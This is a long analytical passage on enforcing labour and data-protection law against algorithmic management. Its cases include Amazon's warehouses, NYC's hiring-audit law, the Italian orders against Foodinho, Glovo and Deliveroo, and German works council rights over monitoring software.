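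Inspectors visited Amazon's Kent warehouse three times, according to a legal filing by the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries (2023). They used the first visit, in September 2021, mainly to walk around and decide which areas to examine. Specialists in occupational medicine and ergonomics supported the case, and a declaration by Harrison, Rempel and Harris-Adamson (2023) records a visit in January 2022. The department evaluated 12 work processes and found that 10 created a serious risk of back, shoulder, wrist and knee injuries. *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2022) attributes the risk to lifting, carrying and twisting at a fast pace. The department fined Amazon $60,000 for what it considered a wilful violation.

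In a separate citation about delivery drivers in Sumner, the department alleged that the pace of work left drivers too little time to lift the way Amazon's own safety training had taught them, The Columbian reports. Amazon appealed. The argument is good because Amazon itself defined the safe method. It is also easy to test. For example, if a correct lift takes 12 seconds and the expected rate allows nine seconds per parcel, a driver cannot meet the rate while following the training.

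The company also contested the four earlier citations, and Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed them in July 2024 after months of testimony. He ruled that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs, according to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). The department objected that injuries in its previous cases had never come close to the level at Amazon. The state's appeals board refused to review the ruling that October, and the department said it would take the case to a higher court. Amazon said the decision confirmed that its jobs were safe.

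A high injury rate for a whole warehouse cannot by itself answer the judge's objection. American regulators usually calculate the rate as follows, because 200,000 hours is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year:

injury rate = number of injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

An inspector who has only a warehouse's overall injury rate cannot tell which job is dangerous. Suppose a warehouse has 50 injuries in a million hours worked, a rate of 10 per 200,000 hours. Its loaders had 30 of these injuries in 200,000 hours, a rate of 30, while everyone else had 20 in 800,000 hours, a rate of 5. The overall rate would be the same if every job carried an equal risk. Comparing companies by injury rate can also mislead, because a company that records minor injuries carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

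Even the loaders' rate of 30 does not prove that speed is the cause, because loading is heavy work at any pace. An inspector would have to compare fast and slow hours in the same job. If half of the loaders' hours were fast and accounted for 20 of the 30 injuries, the rate would be 40 in fast hours and 20 in slow ones. Some of that gap might still come from the holiday season, which brings inexperienced staff and larger parcels as well as faster work. The best comparison would be between fast and slow days for the same experienced workers handling similar loads. For strains that develop over months, the inspector would need a longer record of each person's pace.

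Scanners in systems like Amazon's record the time of each item, so an inspectorate could link those records to injury reports. It would need to ask for them early, because Amazon kept its French indicators for only 31 days and a shoulder injury may take longer than that to appear. Privacy rules that limit how long records are kept can therefore remove evidence about workers' safety. A company could reduce this conflict by keeping hourly totals without names and saving individual records when somebody reports an injury.

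Companies may also have done their own studies of work pace and injuries. Staff of a US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that an internal Amazon project had linked the speed of work to injuries, and that the company had rejected changes the project recommended. Amazon replied that a second internal team had reviewed the analysis and found it invalid. An internal study can help to prove what a company knew, but an inspector should also ask for the data and any critical review, since an early analysis may be wrong.

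### Staff, skills and cooperation

The Spanish inspectorate's results owe a lot to preparation. Since 2017, outside experts and officials who took part in earlier investigations have trained its inspectors on platform work every six months. A special unit coordinates some cases that involve several regions. EU-OSHA describes platform investigations as slow and expensive, and found that many EU inspectorates lacked the staff and resources for safety work in general.

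Poland's inspectorate declined to take part in the agency's study, although one Polish inspector answered questions in writing in another capacity. Around the end of 2021, when the study was written up, the inspectorate believed it lacked the right tools to inspect platforms and planned no inspections aimed at them. The inspector said this was because platform work was new and there were no specific EU rules. Polish academics and trade unionists thought the inspectorate already had the necessary competence.

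The inspectorate's record partly supports the critics. In 2019 it carried out two inspections at Uber's Polish company and 27 at other companies, including the "partner" firms through which many Uber drivers work. These covered 265 workers and found pay below the minimum hourly rate, missing safety training and civil contracts where the law required employment contracts. Inspectors could establish all of this with ordinary methods, but they would have needed other skills to find out whether Uber's software encouraged drivers to work dangerously long hours. The fines were small, totalling about 2,335 euros for nine people.

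Poland also had an unusually wide legal basis, because some of its safety duties extend to people who are not employees, although lawyers disagree about how far. In many other countries, inspectors have to decide whether a rider is an employee before they can apply safety law. Spain did far more with a narrower rule, which suggests that a clear mandate and trained staff matter at least as much as how widely the law applies.

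Cooperation between agencies can supply some of the missing information. Complaints and reports from the police, border guards and road transport inspectors led to the Polish inspections. In Belgium, labour and social security inspectors worked together on Deliveroo, and unions encouraged riders to join the lawsuit. But cooperation can also discourage witnesses. The Polish inspections identified 26 people living in the country illegally, and a rider without papers has reason to avoid an inspector who works with border guards. Riders may also keep quiet because they fear the platform will close their accounts.

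### What complaints miss: New York's hiring law

An inspectorate that waits for complaints will receive few from people who are afraid, and even fewer from people who do not know that software affected them. New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few cases in which this problem has been measured. The law requires employers that use automated tools in hiring and promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6.

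The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors phoned the city's general hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

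The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the department's check of 32 companies that had published bias audits. The department had identified one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits, the independence of the bias auditors and the way companies had published the results. In these cases the department had not used its formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

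The gap is large, but the 17 findings are potential violations, and one company could account for several of them. The Comptroller did not count how many of the 32 companies had broken the law. Every company in the sample had published an audit, so the sample also leaves out the employers most likely to have ignored the law. Neither count can therefore be used to estimate how many employers in the city comply.

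The law's definitions make it hard to find employers that should have published an audit but haven't. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than this and therefore publish no audit. An agency that reads only published audits will never check that decision, and a rejected candidate has no way to challenge it. Testing the decision would require the kind of evidence about human review that the Garante sought from Foodinho.

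The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. The first point is weak, because an agency that receives few complaints and overlooks problems in its own sample would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. Limited resources are a better reason, but a small staff could still read 32 published summaries carefully.

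The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its staff will consult the technology office, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the department declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, although it may review some of them.

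## Ordering changes and checking that they happen

It is much harder to check whether a company has changed its software than whether it has paid a fine, which anyone with the accounts can do. The Garante fined Foodinho in 2021 and ordered it to change its practices. In November 2024 it found that the company had made no significant change to its use of riders' data since that order, and that most of the practices at issue in the new case were still going on. It then issued much more detailed orders. In 2026 Milan prosecutors went further and had a court appoint an administrator inside the company.

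### From the first fine to the second

A Milan court annulled the 2021 fine of 2.6 million euros as excessive because it came to 7.29% of Foodinho's annual turnover, according to Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Supreme Court judges have the authority to review and potentially revise*. That implies a turnover of about 36 million euros. The GDPR's maximum is 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher. Since 4% of Foodinho's turnover was only about 1.4 million, the maximum was 20 million, and the fine was well below it.

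*Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice* reports that the Court of Cassation held that the percentage is not meant to lower the penalty. The ruling, which Freshfields' *Italian Supreme Court clarifies guidelines for quantifying GDPR sanctions* (2023) dates to 22 September 2023, also allows judges to reduce a fine they consider too high. An authority that gets the amount wrong therefore need not lose the whole fine.

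Foodinho had meanwhile redesigned its score, but riders with high scores still chose their shifts first. The 2021 order had required the company to prevent improper or discriminatory uses of ratings from customers and business partners (Wikilabour, 2021). The next version dropped the partners' ratings, which had counted for 5% of the score, but raised the weight of customers' ratings from 15% to 33% in Florence. A company may give ratings more weight if it guards against prejudiced ones, but in 2024 the Garante had to order those safeguards again.

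The second fine was 5 million euros, or about 137 euros for each active rider. Foodinho said it would pay the reduced rate of half, or 2.5 million euros, which is slightly less than the full amount of the first fine, although the second covered a longer list of violations.

### Orders with deadlines

Most of the 2024 orders specify a task and a deadline, which makes them more interesting than the fine. Foodinho later obtained extensions, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

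| What Foodinho had to do | Original deadline | Extended deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Delete riders' biometric data | 30 days | 120 days |
| Reword its messages about blocks and deactivations, correct its privacy notices, set retention periods, and let staff ignore the algorithm's output | 60 days | 150 days |
| Check the accuracy of its algorithms, prevent discriminatory use of ratings, and stop riders losing work for refusing jobs | Start within 60 days, finish within another 90 | Start within 150 days, finish within another 90 |
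| Limit the data its app sends to outside companies | Start within 60 days, finish within another 120 | Start within 150 days, finish within another 120 |

The deadlines ran from the day Foodinho received the decision. Counted from the date of the decision, they required the accuracy checks to start by mid-April 2025 and end by mid-July. The ban on using biometric data had no grace period.

The Garante also asked Foodinho for a documented report on what it had done, and could fine the company for not sending one. But the order does not require Foodinho to publish the report or hire an independent auditor. Riders therefore have to trust the company to test itself and the authority to check what it reports.

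The order on accuracy sets no error measure or pass mark, so Foodinho could choose an easy test. It could report that its software applied the formula correctly to 99.9% of riders, even if many of the records fed into the formula were wrong. A better test would check those records. The system recorded a no-show if a rider did not check in between 25 minutes before a slot began and 10 minutes after. An inspector could take 500 recorded no-shows and search the app's logs for failed attempts to check in. If 20 of the no-shows were recorded because the app crashed when the rider tried to check in, 4% would be false.

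The order on ratings rightly requires Foodinho to repeat the check every time it changes how the algorithm uses feedback. Otherwise, the results would soon apply to a score that was no longer in use. But the requirement is too narrow. In Florence, Foodinho could move 10 percentage points of weight from deliveries to high-demand slots and leave customer ratings at 33%. It would not have to repeat the check, although the change would hurt riders who cannot work on weekend evenings.

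Outsiders can verify a few of the orders. Foodinho had to switch off GPS when the app is in the background and show an icon when GPS is active. Riders can see the icon, and researchers can log the app's requests for location as they did before. Other orders leave no trace on a phone. For example, Foodinho must review every six months which operators in other countries can see Italian riders' data, and only someone with access to the back end can tell whether the review removed anyone's access.

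### Comparing the remedies

Authorities and courts can choose from several remedies, and some are much easier to verify than others.

| Remedy | What the company must do | How to verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Pay a sum once | Check the payment | The company can pay and change nothing |
| Disclosure order | Describe the system or hand over records | Compare the answer with the database and the live system | The company writes the description |
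| Reinstatement | Reopen a worker's account | Compare the worker's job offers and pay before and after | An open account may bring little work |
| Penalty payment | Pay more for each day of delay | Compare what the company delivered with the order | A vague order leaves room to argue about whether the delay has ended |
| Ban on a data use | Stop collecting or using certain data | Inspect the app's traffic, the database and suppliers' systems | Other data may serve the same purpose |
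| Periodic accuracy check | Test the system's results regularly | Repeat part of the test on a fresh sample | The company may choose an easy test |
| Court-appointed administrator | Accept a supervisor beside its managers | Compare pay and working conditions with the records | The administrator depends on records the company keeps |

Reinstatement helps the worker most directly. A court has ordered Glovo to take back a rider "dismissed by the algorithm", according to an il manifesto headline carried by Zazoom's *Rider Glovo il gip respinge l'istanza del pm* (2026). Someone should check a reinstated rider's account again after a month, because the software may put the rider last in line for orders even if the login works.

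Penalty payments suit orders that a company can obey in one identifiable step. At 4,000 euros a day, the rate in the Dutch case against Uber, three months of delay would have cost Foodinho about 360,000 euros. Such a payment would work well for an order to switch off GPS in the background but badly for an order to find "appropriate measures" against discrimination, because the parties could argue for months about whether Foodinho had complied with the second order.

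### The deleted shift data

Every remedy except the fine depends on records, and these may no longer exist. In Milan, four riders were suing Foodinho for recognition as employees, or for similar protections, and for unpaid wages and contributions from 2019 to 2025. The judge had asked for documents about shifts and the incentive system. According to LaPresse, Foodinho's general manager for Italy, Rafael Narvaez Gracia, told the court at a hearing on 13 January 2026 that the company had deleted its historical shift data from 19 May 2025, on the instructions of its privacy officer.

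Foodinho argued that the data no longer existed because the company had abolished the incentive system. The riders' lawyers found this implausible and pointed out that the file in a similar case contained such data. Narvaez Gracia testified that he did not know how the earlier system worked or whether it penalised riders. The company offered to settle for 13.5% of the amount claimed (2,700 euros on a claim of 20,000 euros), without recognising an employment relationship.

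The privacy officer may have had a good reason. The GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and the Garante had found Foodinho in breach of this rule in 2021 and 2024. The 2024 decision ordered the company to set proper retention periods. The extended deadline for doing so was around mid-April 2025, about five weeks before the deletion began. The order may have prompted the deletion, although Narvaez Gracia's reported testimony does not establish this.

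Even so, the order did not require Foodinho to delete everything. The GDPR lets a company keep data that it or somebody else needs for a legal claim, and a worker can ask the company to preserve such data without using them for anything else. In March 2023 Foodinho told the Garante that it kept riders' location data partly for labour proceedings and inspections, and that its ten-year limit covered those data too. By March 2024, seven court rulings listed by the Garante had applied employee protections to Foodinho's riders, so the company had good reason to expect more claims.

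Deleting records of past shifts in May 2025 could also have made it impossible for the Garante to repeat Foodinho's tests. If the extended deadlines ran from November 2024, the company had until mid-July 2025 to check the accuracy of its algorithms and the effects of refusing jobs, and those records are among the best evidence for both.

A company can't keep a map of every rider's movements indefinitely in case one of them sues. But its duties to delete data and to preserve evidence conflict much less if it separates the data. A judge working out how much someone worked needs the slots, the check-ins and the login times. To assess the incentives, the judge also needs the rider's scores and the version of the formula in force at the time. Foodinho could have moved these records to an archive that only a few named people could open, kept them until workers could no longer bring claims, and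 deleted the detailed GPS routes much earlier. Before an authority orders a company to delete data, it should ask about pending cases and specify what the company must preserve.

A court can also test a company's claim that evidence is gone. It can ask for the privacy officer's written instruction, the deletion log and a list of backups. Glovo's Spanish parent company ran the platform, so it may hold copies. Foodinho stored location data on a server in Ireland and told the Garante that it kept chats with riders for 36 months. Riders have invoices, emails and bank statements. The date Foodinho learned of the four riders' claim also matters, because deleting relevant records after that would be much harder to defend.

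If no records are found, the judge has to decide which side their absence should count against. In Bologna, Deliveroo lost a disputed point partly because it failed to explain a calculation that no one else could. With a similar approach in Milan, a company would gain nothing by deleting records. But this would be harsh on a company that had followed a reasonable retention policy in good faith, which is why the instruction and its date are so important.

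### Administrators at Foodinho and Deliveroo

In February 2026 Foodinho and Deliveroo's Italian company both came under judicial control. Under this measure a court appoints an administrator to work beside a company's managers and help them end an illegal situation, as Il Post's *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario* (2026) explains. The company can propose changes to the prosecutors to try to get the measure lifted. Paolo Storari, the Milan prosecutor in both cases, had already used similar measures against large companies in logistics, retail and fashion.

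The prosecutors allege *caporalato*, a labour exploitation offence that Italian courts used to associate mainly with gangmasters on farms. At Foodinho, their evidence included testimony from 39 migrant workers, according to Eurofound's *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute* (2026). Investigators found that riders received an average of 2.50 euros per delivery. Prosecutors put this pay below the poverty threshold, in some cases by more than 75%. In the Deliveroo case, more than 50 riders said they earned 3 to 5 euros per delivery. The measure there covered a workforce of about 23,000 (Eurofound, 2026). Both companies promised to cooperate with the authorities.

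These remain allegations in a criminal investigation. The testimony is good evidence of how some riders lived and worked, but the 39 witnesses are roughly one in a thousand of Foodinho's 40,000 or so riders in Italy. To estimate how many riders were below the poverty threshold, investigators needed pay records, which the administrators could examine from inside the company.

The administrator at Foodinho had to make sure that riders got the correct legal status and that the company followed labour law. The first task soon caused trouble because Foodinho and the prosecutors disagreed about the riders' status.

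### Which hours the pay rise covers

Domani's *Glovo, i pm di Milano* reports that Foodinho asked the judge in June 2026 to lift the control. The company offered to raise the minimum for a delivery from 2.50 to 3 euros and the hourly minimum from 10 to 14 euros, and proposed a new collective agreement. It tested the new pay system for a month, and the administrators analysed the June earnings of about 26,000 riders, around 65% of the workforce. This analysis is far better evidence of pay than the original testimony.

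The dispute centred on how to define an hour of work. Foodinho had paid for the time its platform estimated a delivery would take, and now proposed to pay for "capped actual time" (Vinciguerra, 2026, *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo*). The software divides each delivery into four segments and uses statistics to set a maximum time for each. If a rider takes longer, the extra minutes do not count towards pay. For example, if a delivery takes 30 minutes and the caps allow 20, a rider on 14 euros an hour is entitled to at least 4.67 euros, which is 9.33 euros per hour of actual work.

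The administrators calculated that the riders had worked 1,197,000 hours in June and that the algorithm had left out 343,000 of them, nearly 29%, or about 13 hours per rider. A rider who earned only the guaranteed minimum of 14 euros per counted hour would get 10 euros per hour worked (14 × 0.714). This equals the old hourly minimum, but the old system paid for estimated time, which may also have been less than the time riders actually worked. The administrators would have to compare both systems on the same deliveries to find out whether riders gained anything.

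Another of the prosecutors' figures makes the shortfall look much smaller. They alleged that more than half the riders had missed the promised 14 euros an hour, with an average of 13.76. If that average covers all the hours worked, the gap was 24 cents, less than 2%. Both of the prosecutors' figures can be right, because many deliveries pay more than the guaranteed minimum, and on those the excluded minutes make no difference. Glovo maintained that practically all riders reached 14 euros and that the administrators had made a mistake.

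It is also unclear what the 29% covers. Il Post attributes it to the time riders spend waiting between deliveries. But when Italy's competition authority asked for the hours riders had been logged in, Glovo said the figure was not available, Vinciguerra reports. The administrators relied on the data Glovo had given that authority, so their total was probably time spent on deliveries before the caps, excluding unpaid waiting between orders. An order to record login and logout times would settle this. It would also help in the next dispute, since a Turin court ruled in September that Glovo's riders must be paid while they wait for an order.

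In August, Storari opposed lifting the control. He called the calculation "completely opaque" and asked the judge to make Glovo explain the algorithm in terms that workers and the state could understand. He also wanted Glovo to base pay on actual time and to give employment contracts to at least the busiest riders, such as the 4,000 who each make 4,000 deliveries a year. Glovo replied that it had agreed the pay rise, worth about 12 million euros a year, with the prosecutors themselves. It threatened to leave Italy if it had to employ riders.

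On 21 September the judge, Roberto Crepaldi, refused to impose employment contracts because that question belongs to a labour court, according to Zazoom. NT+ Lavoro's *Spazio alla contrattazione per tutelare le condizioni di lavoro* reports his view that the prosecutors' intervention must be limited to guaranteeing minimum pay. The control stayed in place. In February, Eurofound recorded that the Milan tribunal had ordered Glovo to regularise its 40,000 riders, which is hard to reconcile with this ruling. The prosecutors soon appealed, according to Zazoom's *La procura di Milano fa appello al Riesame contro l'ordinanza del gip* (2026).

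The administrators still have useful work to do after the ruling. They must examine how the algorithm counts hours, because a guarantee of minimum pay means little until somebody has defined those hours.

Deliveroo reached an agreement first. In August it promised 14 euros per hour of "estimated active time" and at least 3.77 euros per order, and Storari gave a favourable opinion, according to Sky TG24's *Rider, confermato primo accordo tra Deliveroo e la Procura di Milano* (2026). The fee includes three minutes of waiting at the restaurant. Deliveroo pays for further minutes only up to the city's average wait. If the average is seven minutes and a rider waits ten, the rider gets 93 cents for four extra minutes and nothing for the last three.

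Deliveroo's system therefore also relies on estimates and a cap. The prosecutors may have accepted it because its minimum fee is higher than Glovo's. At 14 euros an hour, Deliveroo's 3.77 euros pays for about 16 minutes and Glovo's 3 euros for about 13. The rule for waiting time is also simple enough for riders to check with a watch, provided Deliveroo tells them the average for their city. Deliveroo hopes that the control will end once somebody has verified its commitments. The obvious way to verify them is the test the administrators used on Glovo, which compared paid time with actual time for every rider over a month.

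### Italy's new penalties

Italy's Legislative Decree 208/2026, which implements the Platform Work Directive, has provided further remedies since 2 December 2026. If software alone deactivates a rider's account, the decision is void (Sky TG24, *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo*, 2026). If workers face discrimination or other violations of their rights, the platform may have to correct its algorithm or, in the most serious cases, switch it off.

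The fines are small, ranging from 3,000 to 10,000 euros, or up to 60,000 if a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns something as important as pay or dismissal. The highest fine would come to 1.50 euros for each of Foodinho's 40,000 riders. Rotunno (2026) had already criticised the draft for its reduced penalties in *Rider, il decreto sul lavoro su piattaforma*. The Garante can still impose much larger fines under the GDPR, but only for breaches of data protection law.

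Making a deactivation void should achieve more than the fine, because a rider who wins can ask for the account back and the company can't write off the lost case as a minor business expense. The decree's one exception lets software suspend an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons such as preventing fraud. A platform could relabel ordinary blocks as security measures, so inspectors should compare the reasons recorded for blocks before and after 2 December. They should also look for riders suspended several times in a row, since three 72-hour suspensions would keep someone out of work for nine days.

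### Four ways compliance can fail

A company can replace a forbidden score with a similar one under another name. Foodinho redesigned its score and kept the name, but riders with low scores still had to choose from the remaining shifts. An inspector can run the same riders' records through the old and new versions and compare which riders score lowest. If riders who had refused jobs or could not work at weekends still score lowest as often as before, the redesign has not helped them. This test requires the old formula and the old records, so the authority should collect both before it orders a change.

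A company can also remove a rule from one part of its system while another part still has the same effect. If Foodinho removed deliveries from its score to comply with the ban on penalising refusals, riders who refused an order could still lose a guaranteed slot or wait longer for the next order. Deliveroo's plan may contain an example. The company abandoned its shift ranking in 2020, but its bonuses now reward volume, with 600 euros at 2,000 orders and another 600 at 4,000. Riders who cannot work long hours will miss these bonuses, just as they would have struggled to reach the top of a ranking. The bonuses may well be lawful, and nothing suggests that Deliveroo designed them to replace the ranking. An inspector should still measure the total effect of a refusal or an illness on work and pay over the following weeks, whichever part of the software causes it.

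Sometimes a platform changes its business model and drops the disputed system. Foodinho told the Milan court that it had abolished its incentive system. If Italian riders no longer have to book slots, a score that controls booking has no purpose, and the Garante's orders about it may have little left to apply to. But the platform still has to decide who gets each order. After a change of model, inspectors can first check whether any program has started to read the unused customer-feedback rating that inspectors found for Italian riders in 2023, and then whether riders with low ratings wait longer for orders than other riders nearby.

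Appeals cause delay even when the company loses. The Court of Cassation restored the Garante's first case 27 months after the original order, and by then Foodinho was using a different score. An appeal is a legitimate way to correct an authority's mistakes, and the Milan judges thought the Garante had made one. To limit the delay, an authority can ask the court to handle the fine separately, so that a dispute over it doesn't hold up changes to the software. It should also find out whether the court has suspended the order. If not, the company has to comply during the appeal, and inspectors can return to check that it does. If the order is suspended, they can at least require dated copies of each version of the system, so that the eventual judgment applies to something they can still examine.

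## Keeping watch between inspections: works councils and unions

The Garante's inspectors visited Foodinho only three times in their second investigation. Priori estimated that Glovo updated its app roughly every week, so most changes came when no inspector was present. Employees use the software every day and may notice a change within hours. In Germany, their works council can also stop the employer from switching on most monitoring software until the two sides agree how to use it.

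### Information, experts and consent

German works councils get their rights from the Works Constitution Act, and section 80(2) obliges employers to give them the information and documents they need for their duties. For AI tools, this duty lasts throughout the project, according to the law firm Covington's guide for employers, *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). Covington adds that the EU's AI Act requires employers to inform the works council before putting a high-risk system into use at work.

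Under other sections of the Act, the council receives information from different parts of the company. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *BR-Rechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025) lists rights concerning the planning of work processes, staffing plans, recruitment and the company's economic situation. A council can compare what it learns from each. For example, managers might present a program to the council as a planning aid, while the figures they give the company's economic committee assume that the program will replace 20 supervisors.

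A council that receives a technical document may not understand it. Section 80(3) allows it to bring in an outside expert at the employer's cost, but it used to have to show that it needed one and to consider the company's own specialists first. A 2021 reform, set out in the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 271/21* (2021), removed these requirements for AI. Zöllner (2024) explains in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that if a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now treats an expert as necessary, and the employer cannot rebut this. The two sides still have to agree on the expert, the scope of the work and the fee, so an employer can delay the appointment.

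The rule also covers only AI software. Foodinho's excellence score was a weighted average, and a German employer using a similar score could argue that the council must still prove it needs an expert. Yet such a score can affect workers as much as one based on machine learning.

The council's strongest right is in section 87(1) no. 6, which gives it co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of employees". German courts read "designed" to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an employer can't avoid negotiation by promising not to look at the data. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule to an ordinary Excel spreadsheet that recorded attendance, and refused to exempt minor or commonplace tools.

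If an employer switches on such a system without the council's agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop its use. Other parts of section 87 cover working hours and performance-related pay, so a council can also negotiate over software that draws up shifts or calculates bonuses.

### From announcement to agreement

An invented example shows how these rights work together. A transport company with 300 drivers wants to equip its vans with software that records location, speed and braking, and gives each driver a weekly safety score out of 100.

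The company has to tell the works council while it is still planning the purchase. The council asks for the supplier's contract, a list of the data the software collects, its standard reports and the names of everyone who will have access. It also asks about functions the company has not bought yet, because a supplier can often switch these on later without any work on the vans.

The supplier uses machine learning to detect dangerous driving, so the council can call in an expert. She asks for a month of trial data without drivers' names and finds that the score drops 5 points for each sharp braking per 100 kilometres. Drivers on motorway routes brake sharply twice per 100 kilometres and score 90, while city drivers do so eight times and score 60. Most of the gap comes from the routes, so the council asks the company to compare drivers only with others on similar routes, and the company agrees.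 A council can correct an unfair comparison this way before anyone receives a bad score, whereas the courts in Bologna and Palermo ruled on scores that had already determined who could choose shifts first.

The two sides can't agree on discipline, because the company wants to use low scores as grounds for formal warnings. Either side can now take the dispute to an arbitration body, the *Einigungsstelle*. It has an equal number of members from each side and a neutral chair, often a labour judge. If the sides can't agree on a chair, a labour court appoints one. The chair abstains from the first vote but votes in a second if there is no majority. The employer pays the costs.

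In this case the chair persuades both sides to accept a compromise. The company may use the scores to offer training, but may look at an individual driver's data for disciplinary purposes only after an accident. If the two sides had not agreed, the arbitration body could have imposed terms, which either side could have challenged in court.

The result is a works agreement, which binds the company and applies directly to the employees it covers. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice, but its terms on co-determined matters stay in force until new ones replace them, so the company can't cancel the agreement and start issuing warnings the next day.

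Between inspections, an agreement is useful only if the council can check whether managers follow it. The company and the council in the example could include these clauses.

| Clause | What it could provide | What the council can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Scores serve only to plan training | Whether a warning cites a score or followed soon after a low one |
| Data and storage | The software collects only listed data, and the company deletes individual trips after 30 days | Whether the database contains other data or older trips |
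| Access | Two trainers see individual scores, and managers see depot averages | Whether anyone else has permission |
| Logs | The council can see who opened or exported data | Whether managers looked up particular drivers |
| Updates | The company gives four weeks' notice and needs consent for new functions | Whether the current version and settings match the last notice |
| Review | The company reports results by route, depot and age group after six months | Whether some groups still get lower scores |
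| Breaches | The company switches off a disputed function until the sides settle the matter | Whether the function is really off |

Access to the logs lets the works council enforce several of the other clauses. If only trainers may see individual scores, a log showing that a depot manager exported 40 drivers' records is clear evidence of a breach. But the logs don't show what someone did after reading a score, or whether a trainer gave a manager the figures by phone. To find out, the council would have to compare the logs with warnings issued to drivers and ask drivers what their managers had told them.

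A clause against using data for discipline also gives employees limited protection. The Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that a works agreement can't stop a court from considering evidence in a dismissal case. An employer that breaks its promise may therefore still use the data to win the case. Employees can claim compensation for some breaches, but the sums may be small. In 2025 the same court awarded an employee 200 euros because his employer, while testing new personnel software, had sent its parent company more of his data than a works agreement allowed.

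In 2026, an employer and its works council settled a dispute over a software module that reports the condition of vehicles in the company's driving service. The law firm Kluge Recht (2026) has published the settlement with the names removed. The parties agreed to negotiate a works agreement on location tracking and telemetry, meaning data that the vehicles send automatically. Until they conclude it, the employer may not use the module to monitor performance or behaviour. It must also inform the council before it takes any disciplinary or similar step based on the module's data. The parties meet on the first Wednesday of every month to discuss the module.

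The settlement is practical for a system that a company already wants to use, because vehicles can report faults while the negotiations continue. It leaves open how the council would find out if somebody had used the data secretly. The council can ask at the monthly meetings, but unless it can see the logs, it has to rely on the employer's answer.

Large companies may introduce dozens of tools a year, and negotiating each one separately would overwhelm both sides. A framework agreement can set the procedure once and leave only the details of each tool to an annex. Grasy's *Künstliche Intelligenz Rahmenvereinbarungen*, a guide from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, covers such agreements. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model works agreement with commentary, uses Deutsche Telekom as an example of regulating AI through continuing dialogue.

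### ChatGPT on private accounts

A works council has no right to co-determination over a tool that the employer cannot use to monitor staff. A global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its staff to use ChatGPT at work through private accounts and at their own expense, and published guidelines on its intranet. The works council asked for an injunction against the use of ChatGPT and the guidelines, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The Hamburg labour court refused in January 2024. Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the court saw no risk of the employer monitoring employees, because they used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser.

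The council had also relied on its rights over workplace conduct and health protection, but LexBlog reports that the court rejected those arguments too. Guidelines on how to do a task generally concern the work itself, which an employer may direct without the council's consent.

The ruling is sensible on these facts but narrow. If the company had bought business accounts that let managers see who used them and how often, the software would have been capable of monitoring staff. Use can also become less voluntary if colleagues who use ChatGPT finish twice as many reports and managers start to expect that pace. The council would then have to use its information rights or object to how the company measures output.

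### Amazon's scanners in Winsen

Amazon won a more important case over its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. Employees there use handheld scanners that record which item they put in which basket or shelf compartment. Software links each step to the employee's profile and produces performance figures accurate to the minute. In 2020 Lower Saxony's data protection authority, LfD Niedersachsen, barred Amazon from continuously collecting certain performance data, and Amazon sued.

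The administrative court in Hannover held part of the hearing in the warehouse and ruled for Amazon in February 2023. DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2023), a legal newsletter from Germany's research network, gives the fullest account of the court's reasons. The judges accepted that Amazon needed current figures to move people between tasks, prevent backlogs and meet its delivery promises. They also thought the data helped Amazon identify training needs and gave it an objective basis for feedback and promotions. They considered the intrusion limited because Amazon monitored its staff openly, took other factors into account in personnel decisions and did not record conversations or physical movements.

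The last point is doubtful. A scanner doesn't follow a worker's arms, but if each shelf has a fixed place, the sequence of scans roughly records where the worker went and how long it took. The authority's main objection was that Amazon could manage its logistics with less data about individuals. One could test this by giving supervisors only team figures for a month and measuring whether backlogs increased. If they did not, Amazon would find it hard to justify continuous individual figures for logistics, although it might still want them for feedback.

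Several employees testified that the recording did not seriously burden them and that they valued objective feedback. That evidence deserves some weight, because workers may well prefer being judged on figures to depending on a supervisor's sympathies. But witnesses who still work for Amazon have a reason to be careful about what they say, and a few volunteers can't represent a whole warehouse. An anonymous survey would have been more reliable. LfD Niedersachsen appealed to the higher administrative court in Lüneburg, and the appeal was still pending when the authority wrote its annual report for 2023.

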